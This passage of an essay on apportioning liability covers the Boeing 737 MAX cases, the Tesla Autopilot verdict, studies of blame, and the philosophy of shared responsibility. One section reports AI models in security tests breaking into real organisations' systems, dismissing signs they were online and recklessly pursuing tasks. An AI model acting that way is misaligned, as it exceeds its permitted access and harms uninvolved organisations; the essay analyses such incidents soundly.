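In the narrower criminal case, prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for these acts in a deferred prosecution agreement (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 5th Cir. 2026), which included $2.5 billion in fines and compensation (Shepardson, 2021). American companies are criminally liable for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, so the charge rested on a form of vicarious liability and did not depend on any flaw in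 Boeing's procedures as a whole.

Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of hiding from the regulator that MCAS could now operate at low speeds. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

Forkner's acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission, because the jury could convict him only if it was sure of his guilt on the evidence at his trial. But it left Boeing responsible for a deception that no court had attributed to any individual. The ferry company, by contrast, had escaped conviction because prosecutors could not find a guilty person in its senior management. Boeing had a strong reason to settle regardless, since a conviction might have put its government contracts at risk.

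The later stages of the case did not produce a conviction either. In May 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms. According to Fortune (2025), they argued that a trial might end with a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment. The judge dismissed the charge that November. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and later refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

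The families of those killed in Ethiopia got further in the civil courts. Boeing admitted it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that helped cause the crash, and said it did not blame the pilots or anybody else. In the *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2021), it accepted liability for all the compensatory damages the families who signed could prove. The order also dismissed those families' claims against Rosemount Aerospace, which had made the sensor, and Rockwell Collins, which had supplied the software. It did not cover the Lion Air crash.

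This spared the families a long argument about how much each company had contributed, and some have since won large awards. In May 2026 a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737* (2026). The sum consisted of $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. The families of two other victims, who had both worked for the United Nations, won more than $28 million and $29 million (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports the second award).

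If the robot's maker did the same, it would pay the pedestrian $1,000,000 and release the developer, as in the strictest form of channelling. That would be quick and simple for her. But Boeing could afford to do it, was insured, and had written the software's specification, so it gave up less than it might seem by not blaming its suppliers. In return, the parties agreed to stop gathering evidence about liability, and the families who signed gave up any claim to punitive damages.

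### A misconfigured test

It is harder to decide which organisation is responsible when one company builds a test for another company's product. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets in a simulation and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards that normally block such attacks, as is standard in these tests.

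Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular, and described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, tending to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

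The change affects how responsibility should be divided. If the open connection was the whole problem, much of the responsibility could lie with whoever set up the environment. If the models were also reckless, their developer contributed a separate failure, and the two failures jointly caused the harm. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is easier to believe on this point because it counts against the company. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

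In July the company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles Goetze's view that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm caused by their systems even when they are not to blame, because of their special connection to what they built. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself, and said it had asked its partners to check that environments were sealed before each test and to monitor the models as they ran. Taking responsibility for repairs is admirable, but it does not commit a company to paying the victims.

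Meta responded differently after one of its models hacked another company during a test. It said that a misconfiguration by its tester, Irregular, had given the model internet access, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The article adds that several companies could face claims over a single incident and then bring claims against one another. A common enterprise rule would let the victim claim from either the AI company or its tester, and leave them to settle who was responsible for the internet access. Without that rule, she may first have to investigate a contract and a network configuration that she has never seen.

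Current law does not go that far. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful, so a victim would have to prove that a company was negligent in its testing, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, also a law professor, thought the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that those who host or deploy a model should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Vicarious liability would probably not help, because a testing company is normally an independent contractor.

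Criminal liability would be even harder to establish. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that one part of the US computer crime statute requires only recklessness, and could apply to a company that deliberately disables safeguards while keeping a system connected to outside networks. Anthropic deliberately ran its models without safeguards, but says that neither it nor its partner knew about the connection. According to the Tech Policy Lab, Calo also doubts that a prosecution over a similar incident would succeed, although he thinks it is now easier to argue that companies should anticipate such incidents.

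The case would be harder if one employee knew that the safeguards were off and another knew that the connection was open, but they never spoke. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. Applying this rule to AI companies would stop poor communication from becoming a defence, as it had for the ferry company. It could also be unfair, since a company might be found guilty based on knowledge that no single employee had. Negligence avoids this problem because a court can ask whether a careful company would have made sure that the two employees talked.

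### Who pays when a company pays

Companies pay fines with money that would otherwise go to shareholders, staff or customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. Kaiserman replies that punishing a person also hurts innocent people, such as the offender's children, and that most of us accept this as a side effect. The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner suffers along with his family, whereas the managers who caused a company's failure may have collected their bonuses and left before the company is fined.

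Shareholders have a fairly weak complaint, because they would have kept the savings if the company had skimped on safety and got away with it, and they cannot normally lose more than they invested. Employees who lose their jobs have a stronger complaint. But the objection has much less force against compensation than against fines, because the victim did nothing wrong either, and she bears the loss if the company does not pay her.

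Fines also have to be large enough to deter companies. Only about $244 million of Boeing's $2.5 billion agreement in 2021 was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Shepardson reported that the crashes had already cost the company about $20 billion by then, so the penalty added only about 1% to that total. A fine would not deter the robot's courier firm, because it has no money left.

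### Hiding behind the company

A more serious worry is that company liability lets individuals avoid scrutiny. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Samya Stumo's great-uncle, objected that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensatory damages and that lawyers would no longer be able to question its top executives. Stumo's family did not sign the agreement, but a court dismissed their claims for punitive damages against executives and suppliers. The family's lawyers said they would appeal.

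Shareholders have had little more success in making Boeing's leaders pay. They settled a lawsuit against the directors over the crashes for $237.5 million, but insurers paid it. A Delaware court later dismissed a similar suit over safety problems that led to a panel blowing out of another MAX in 2024, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Treating a company as one agent does not excuse the people within it. Boeing's responsibility for an aircraft does not reduce that of the people who approved it, unless there is only a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome. Prosecutors can also wrongly overlook the company, as they arguably did after the Uber crash, when they charged only the driver.

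One remedy is to keep better records of who decides what. Since 2016, British banks have had to set out each senior manager's responsibilities in writing, and regulators can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. A similar rule for AI companies might require a named executive to approve each test that runs without safeguards. The executive would need the power to refuse, because otherwise they would be blamed for tests they could not prevent.

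### Guilt by membership

Company liability might also lead people to blame the wrong individuals. In 1948, the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it makes people guilty of what others did. If the public decides that the company that developed the robot injured a pedestrian, an engineer who wrote only the code for the battery display may be blamed by his neighbours for the injury.

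His neighbours would be making a mistake that defenders of group agency can easily avoid. David Cooper argued that claims about a group do not imply claims about particular members, because the same group can exist with different people in it. Kaiserman imagines somebody who kills for a terrorist organisation without knowing that it has expelled him. He seems no more or less responsible for the death than he would have been as a member. Membership therefore does not determine how much blame the battery engineer deserves, and neither would resigning the day before the accident.

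Members can still have duties that come from the company's failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes blame for past harm from *forward-looking* responsibility, which concerns who should put the harm right and prevent more. An engineer who joins the developer a year after the accident deserves no blame for it, but if she works on detection, she ought to find out why the robot failed to detect the pedestrian.

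## Can shares be measured? The Tesla Autopilot verdict and studies of blame

A court that treats a company as one body does not have to divide responsibility among its staff, but it may still have to divide the damages between the company and others at fault. In the robot accident, the court assigned round shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. Several liability, fault thresholds, contribution claims and reallocation all depend on percentages like these, so it matters how a court arrives at them and whether a second court with the same evidence would arrive at the same ones.

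### What American juries weigh

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors for assigning shares of responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

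The second factor is hard to reconcile with the Institute's statement that factual cause has no degrees. In its comments on section 8, the Institute mostly avoids the contradiction by explaining the strength of a causal connection in other terms, such as how remote the conduct was from the harm and how well the harm matches the risk that the conduct created. If a driver speeds past a school and hits a child, the match is close. The connection is much weaker if speeding only puts his car under a tree as it falls and injures his passenger, even though she would have been unhurt if he had driven more slowly.

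The Institute gives no formula for combining the two factors. Suppose jurors in the robot case would assign 10% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the maker and 60% to the courier firm if only conduct counted. For causal strength, they accept the 60%, 20% and 20% that Kaiserman's measure produced. Giving the factors equal weight makes the shares 35%, 25% and 40%. Giving conduct four times the weight of causation makes them 20%, 28% and 52%, which is close to what the court found. This change in weights alone reduces the developer's share of the damages from $350,000 to $200,000.

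Real jurors probably do not calculate like this. They usually write a percentage on a form without giving reasons, so nobody can check how they weighed the factors.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how such a percentage works in practice. The case concerned Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that steer a car within its lane and control its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

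On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but the car continued to steer.

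McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

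McGee admitted that he had not been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at that speed. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, including once on this trip. He could regain access by shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.

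### Three alleged defects

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate, argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways. Tesla told owners to use its steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane county road. The car monitored drivers' attention by detecting their hands on the wheel, not by tracking their eyes. Its emergency braking and collision warnings did not respond to the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings.

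In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Of the more than 70 models with driver-assistance systems in 2019, only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted its system to approved roads, and only four used cameras to monitor the driver. Tesla added that no car on sale could have prevented this crash at McGee's speed with his foot on the accelerator.

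The claim about sole causation seems too strong. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, but that does not rule out that others could have prevented it too. Tesla has a better argument about what a different design would have achieved. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Other drivers had crashed at the same junction without using Autopilot.

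On the other side, one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, which might explain why he felt able to reach down. But he also said he knew it was his job to stop at signs. The jury had to decide from this mixed evidence whether a better design would have saved Benavides Leon, and then express its view of everyone's conduct in percentages.

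### From 33% to $43 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant. But Florida allows a jury to assign fault to people outside the case, and in August 2025 the jury put 67% on him and 33% on Tesla. Florida generally uses several liability in negligence and product cases, so the judge multiplied each award by 0.33.

| | Damages found by the jury | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
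|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 | $39,530,000 |
| Dillon Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 | $46,900,000 |
| Total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 | $86,430,000 |

The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the same total for the parents. Tesla cites $42,570,000 as the compensatory award against it, although one heading in its motion gives the figure as $42.3 million. Press reports usually round the sum to $43 million.

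The plaintiffs settled with McGee for an undisclosed amount, so he does not owe the $86,430,000 in the last column. The settlement was probably much smaller, since few drivers have that much money or insurance.

Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, about three times as much. If the court had subtracted what McGee paid in his settlement, Tesla would have owed almost all of that. If the court had instead subtracted McGee's percentage of the fault, as the American Law Institute recommends, Tesla would still have owed $42,570,000.

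The jury's split looks like one third and two thirds, rounded to whole percentages. If so, the jurors may simply have felt that McGee was twice as responsible as Tesla. Tesla would have owed $32,250,000 if its share had been a quarter, and $64,500,000 if it had been a half. On the same evidence, a juror could argue for a quarter because McGee ignored so many warnings, or for a half because the crash needed both his inattention and Tesla's design. The Shapley value would also give a half in that situation.

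### Punitive damages and the value of one percentage point

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not divide. The Washington Legal Foundation complains in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla alone must pay this sum even though the driver was primarily responsible. Tesla's total bill is $242,570,000, or 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although the jury assigned it only 33% of the fault.

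This is not a very convincing objection to leaving the $200 million undivided. Unlike compensation, punitive damages have no fixed total to share out. They punish the defendant's own misconduct, and McGee's recklessness does not make Tesla's conduct any better. The jury also could not have awarded punitive damages against McGee, because he was not a defendant.

Tesla's percentage may still affect the punitive award. Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award. A cap based on Tesla's share alone would be $127,710,000, which would cut the total Tesla owes to $170,280,000. TribLive reported a similar dispute about a pre-trial agreement to limit punitive damages. Tesla said it would owe $172 million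 under the agreement, a figure that seems to come from multiplying its share, rounded to $43 million, by four.

Each percentage point of fault costs Tesla $1,290,000 on the plaintiffs' reading. On Tesla's reading, each point also raises the cap on punitive damages by $3,870,000, for a total of $5,160,000 per point until the cap reaches $200 million. On that reading, lowering Tesla's share from 33% to 25% would save it about $41 million, and the jury never had to explain why it chose 33% rather than 25%.

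Tesla's reading has some logic. The company gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for $300,000 of damage. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap were based on the full loss.

The jury may also have been responding to things other than the crash. Cummings said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jurors awarded punitive damages because Tesla had covered up crash data. In its motion, filed with a transcript of the podcast, Tesla said the judge had ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. If Cummings is right, the same evidence could also have affected the 33%, although what Tesla did with data after the crash cannot have helped cause the crash.

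It is also unclear why the jury set total compensation at $129 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $109 million. Jurors who expected Tesla to pay only a third may have raised the total to make up for it, or they may have thought the injuries warranted more. Researchers would have to vary the percentages in otherwise identical trials to find out.

### The appeal

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported. After the verdict, it asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the result, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

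Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to enter judgment for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

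Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed the same day, that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that this will discourage others from adding any. The worry is reasonable for emergency braking, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there. It is less convincing for road restrictions, because Tesla itself had told drivers not to use the steering feature on roads like this one.

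The two issues in the brief are whether Tesla should be liable at all and whether the punitive damages are lawful. Neither concerns whether the 33% share should have been higher or lower. The appeal could therefore eliminate that figure or leave it in place, but it probably won't produce a better one.

### Trials that Tesla won and cases it settled

Juries had sided with Tesla in earlier Autopilot trials. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, who said her Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. Later that year, a jury in Riverside, California, heard the first Autopilot trial about a fatal crash. The driver, Micah Lee, had been drinking before his Model 3 left the highway and hit a tree, killing him and injuring two passengers. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

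Reuters reported at the time that the Riverside jury voted nine to three, on the fourth day of deliberations. A civil verdict in California needs at least nine votes, so there would have been no verdict if one juror in the majority had switched sides. Marquette University Law School nevertheless describes the decision as an easy one for the jury.

The three juries were not all measuring the same thing, so these results should not be compared directly with the 33%. A jury normally decides whether a product was defective before it divides fault, and if it finds no defect, the manufacturer owes nothing. A juror who thinks there is a 45% chance that a design was defective should therefore assign the company no liability, while one who puts the chance at 55% may assign it a third. The alleged defects also differed, and the victims in Florida were standing outside the car and had done nothing wrong.

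Settlements have kept other juries from adding to the evidence. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, a pedestrian hit in Arizona in 2023 by a Tesla using the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving system. Her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver, so a jury might again have divided responsibility between the two.

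Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that another case settled in September. Genesis Mendoza Martinez had died when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway. The judge had allowed claims that the name "Autopilot" and some of Elon Musk's statements were misleading. Lambert writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it let a fatal case reach a jury, but this overlooks the Riverside trial.

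The terms of both settlements are secret. Companies also tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the few that reach a verdict are a poor sample for estimating a carmaker's typical share.

### Experiments on drivers and automation

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by using hypothetical crashes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Each could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second intervened and killed her, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for her and the second failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

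When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient on manufacturers if left to set safety standards, and suggested that national regulation may be necessary.

The Florida verdict fits this pattern but is weak evidence for the bias. A human and a machine both failed, and the jury assigned the human two thirds of the blame. However, McGee was speeding, had ignored repeated warnings and was looking at the floor, so an unbiased jury might have assigned him the same share.

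In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to supervise a machine. They asked participants to judge the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer after a crash. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver the most. This comes closer to demonstrating the moral crumple zone, because it shows that people can know a driver had limited control and still give that too little weight.

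In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) report four other experiments, with 1,045 participants in total, that compared crashes caused by the human in a partly automated car with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. The extra blame came partly from stronger negative feelings about being harmed by a machine.

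Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) similarly found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed both human and automated drivers less when the situation was harder, but blamed automated drivers more overall. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues report that people are more willing to hold the maker of a self-driving car liable than a comparable human driver, even when the car was not at fault. The self-driving car seems to attract attention because it is unusual, so people imagine what would have happened without it.

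These results can be reconciled because they mostly concern different kinds of crashes. Awad and colleagues found leniency towards machines when a human had also made a mistake, whereas the harsher judgments mostly concern crashes where only the machine was driving or only the machine made a mistake. People may blame a machine less when they can also blame a careless human. If so, a carmaker could reduce its share of responsibility by keeping a human in the driver's seat, even if the human adds little safety.

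These studies are better evidence that juries may be biased, and in which direction, than of how large the bias is. A court therefore can't use them to calculate a correction to a jury's percentages. In most experiments of this kind, participants rate each party on a separate scale, and the ratings do not have to add up to 100%. If people give a driver 80 out of 100 and a manufacturer 60, the manufacturer's share of the total is 43%, but no participant has said that it should pay 43% of the damages. Participants also read a short description alone, while jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue about it.

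### Finding the agent that failed

Software developers face a similar problem when a group of AI agents fails at a task. They usually have a complete record of what each agent did, which is much more than the Florida jury had.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could use such records to find the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it made the decisive error. They built a benchmark, Who&When, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and step for each failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing.

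In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) later improved on this by having a model infer why a failure happened, propose the smallest correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step 47.5% of the time on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, compared with 16.7% for the baseline, and 29.3% of the time on its more complicated hand-built systems, compared with 12.1%. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better.

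Even a perfect score would not show that software can measure shares, because the benchmark has only one culprit per failure. The decisive error is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, so in the robot accident it would pick only the developer.

Software has an advantage over other evidence because investigators can often rerun the failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) replayed failed runs with individual steps corrected, and also inserted faults into successful runs, so the location of each error was known. An investigator could rerun the robot's last minute a thousand times with better software, then with better brakes, and estimate how often each change prevented the collision. Those estimates would supply the probabilities that Kaiserman's measure needs, but someone would still have to decide how much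 weight to give carelessness alongside causation.

### Holding the same trial many times

The most direct way to test how reliable a jury's percentages are would be to show many mock juries the same recorded trial, let each deliberate separately, and compare their answers. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein made this kind of comparison for punitive damages in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), which asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge companies in personal injury cases. People from different backgrounds largely agreed on how outrageous each company's behaviour was and, on a fixed scale, how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards varied widely.

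For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), the same researchers put about 3,000 people on some 500 mock juries. Deliberation tended to raise dollar awards above what the median juror had wanted beforehand, and it made the awards less predictable.

Percentages of fault may be more consistent than dollar awards, because they run from 0 to 100 and have familiar reference points such as a half and a third, while a dollar award has no upper limit and no obvious reference point. The 33% in the Florida verdict may therefore be more repeatable than the $200 million. But assigning a percentage is harder than rating one company's behaviour, because jurors must weigh both conduct and causation and compare several parties at once.

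The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the percentages that juries assign to the same defendant typically differ from their average by about 15 points, or $19 million in compensatory damages in the Florida case. Researchers would then need roughly 140 juries for each version of the trial to have a good chance of detecting a five-point bias. With six people on each jury, two versions would take nearly 1,700 people. The experiment would be expensive, but smaller than the study of punitive damages.

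Researchers could give jurors two versions of a case, one in which a human supervisor failed to intervene and one in which a backup computer failed in the same way. If jurors assigned the manufacturer a larger share in the second version, they would be shielding it in the first because a person was available to blame. Researchers could also change a fact that should make no difference to fault, such as the defendant's wealth, or tell only some juries how the judge will use their percentages.

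Bias in how juries divide blame is the greater danger to safety, while random variation is the greater danger to fairness in a single case. As we have seen, the robot's maker has a reason to fit better brakes if it expects to bear more than 20% of the loss. If juries assigned it between 15% and 45%, with an average of 30%, it would still fit them, because the high and low verdicts would balance out over many accidents. But they would not balance out for a small company that has only one accident, or for a victim whose other defendant is insolvent. If every jury shifted ten percentage points from the maker to the courier firm, the maker's average would fall to 20% and it would no longer have a financial reason to improve the brakes.

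Close agreement between juries would show that their percentages reflect a stable judgment rather than who happened to sit on the jury, though the juries could still be wrong if they all shared a bias against drivers. If they disagreed widely, courts could still divide damages, but they ought to avoid rules under which one percentage point decides who pays an insolvent defendant's share. They ought also to use coarser fractions such as quarters, which don't imply that anyone can tell 28% from 30%. The robot's developer, its maker and the courier firm might then be assigned 25%, 25% and 50%, which under several liability would shift only $50,000 of the damages from the maker to the developer.

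## Does moral blame divide into fractions?

A jury's percentages have to add up to 100. Suppose an email turns up after the robot trial, showing that the courier firm's manager laughed off three warnings about overloading. A second jury might raise the courier firm's share from 50% to 70%, which would cut the developer's from 20% to 12% and the maker's from 30% to 18%. It is odd to say that the developer now deserves less blame, because its software's failure to detect the pedestrian was just as bad as before, though the new percentages may be a sensible way to divide the damages.

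### Zimmerman's objection

Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that another person's involvement in an outcome does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility for it. He accepted that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but he rejected the idea, often implied by talk of "sharing", that each outcome carries a limited amount of responsibility and that everyone's portion shrinks as more people join in.

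Kaiserman rejects the fixed-sum assumption, which he calls the pie fallacy. Under his alternative principle, Individualism, how responsible an agent is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about that agent, the outcome and the relations between them. The relevant facts are how much the agent's action contributed to causing the outcome, how freely the agent acted, and whether the agent could have foreseen the risk.

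Other people can change these facts. If somebody secretly gives a man a drug that makes him violent, he is not responsible for the injuries he then causes, because he lost control of himself. He would have the same excuse if an illness had caused the outburst.

Kaiserman argues against a fixed total of responsibility by imagining an assassin who kills a man with one shot. In a second version of the case, another assassin's bullet arrives at the same moment and would also have been enough to kill the man. If the total were fixed, the two assassins would have to share it, and the first would be less responsible than before. Yet he fired the same shot with the same intention, and his bullet was still enough to kill. Kaiserman concludes that both assassins are fully responsible.

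*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* describes a real siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. It would be strange to say that each marksman was responsible for a third of the death. An inquest ruled the shots lawful, so the case also shows that someone can be responsible for a death without deserving blame for it.

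People who think that causing a harm means making a difference to it will disagree with Kaiserman about the two assassins, since neither made a difference. But their view also implies that the total amount of responsibility is not fixed, because it makes a lone assassin fully responsible and two assassins hardly responsible at all.

### Two bullets that were both needed

Kaiserman and Zimmerman disagree about Hardy Victim, in which both bullets were needed to kill the victim. Zimmerman treats the second bullet like the other conditions that even a lone gunman needs, so he thinks neither assassin's responsibility is reduced. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is less responsible than a lone killer, because each only contributed to causing the death.

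His defence relies on the distinction between causes and background conditions. Following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, he argues that when we judge responsibility, we treat whatever is normal as background, where "normal" means typical, working as designed or permitted by the rules. On this view, a clear line of fire counts as normal, unlike a second bullet.

Kaiserman's view is still not a fixed-sum view, because the second bullet reduces the assassin's responsibility by the same amount whether a person fired it or it came from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf. The table compares the views, assuming that a fixed total would be divided equally among the people responsible.

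| How the man dies | Assassin's responsibility: Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin's bullet | Full | Full | 100% |
| Two assassins' bullets, either enough | Full | Full | 50% |
| Two assassins' bullets, both needed | Full | Partial | 50% |
| One assassin's bullet and one from the gun on the shelf, both needed | Full | Partial | 100% |

The disagreement matters less for blame than it appears from the table. Kaiserman accepts that the assassins in Hardy Victim may deserve as much blame as a lone killer, since each presumably believed his bullet would be enough and neither could control how tough the victim was. That seems right, so someone who only partly caused a harm may still deserve full blame for it.

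In the robot accident, the software fault could not have injured the pedestrian without either weak brakes or an overloaded robot. Kaiserman would therefore call the developer only partly responsible. But he would say the same if the brakes had failed because of a defect that nobody could have prevented. The developer can reduce its responsibility by showing that its mistake was not enough to cause the accident, but showing that the other companies were careless does not reduce it further.

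### When a user misuses the product

A developer may have a better excuse if somebody deliberately misuses its product. Kaiserman discusses a man who plants a bomb outside a house and lights the fuse, which goes out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it, and the bomb kills him. The bomber seems much less responsible than if his own fuse had burned down. He also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot take on anybody's responsibility, so the reduction does not seem to depend on the passer-by taking some responsibility from him.

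Zimmerman agrees that there is nothing special about an intervening person. He tentatively suggests that such interventions reduce responsibility because they are hard to foresee. Kaiserman replies that the bomber foresaw the death, and that people need not foresee exactly how a harm will happen. In his view, the bomber is less responsible because lighting a fuse that went out was not enough to kill anyone.

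This explanation also covers cases where the intervention makes no difference. If a passenger breaks his leg jumping from a recklessly driven car because he fears for his life, we still hold the driver fully responsible. The passenger chose to jump, but he had no reasonable alternative.

Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* that criminal law handles these cases less well. Under a well-established legal principle, another person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. Suppose a gun trader sells a weapon to a customer she knows is planning a murder, although she does not want the victim to die. By that principle she has not killed anyone, but under English law she would still be convicted of murder as an accomplice and sentenced to life in prison.

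The problem with accomplice liability is that it is all or nothing, however little a person helped. In 1974 a New Mexico court ruled that holding a thief's baby while he took cash from a till was enough to make someone guilty of theft. Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with separate offences of contributing to a harm. The gun trader would then be guilty of contributing to the death, rather than of a murder someone else committed.

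Suppose a software company sells an agent that makes phone calls, and a customer uses it to cheat pensioners out of their savings. If the company knew of the plan, it is partly responsible for the losses, like the gun trader. If the customer hid the plan and got round sensible safeguards, the company is much less responsible, and perhaps not responsible at all, but the customer deserves the same blame in both cases.

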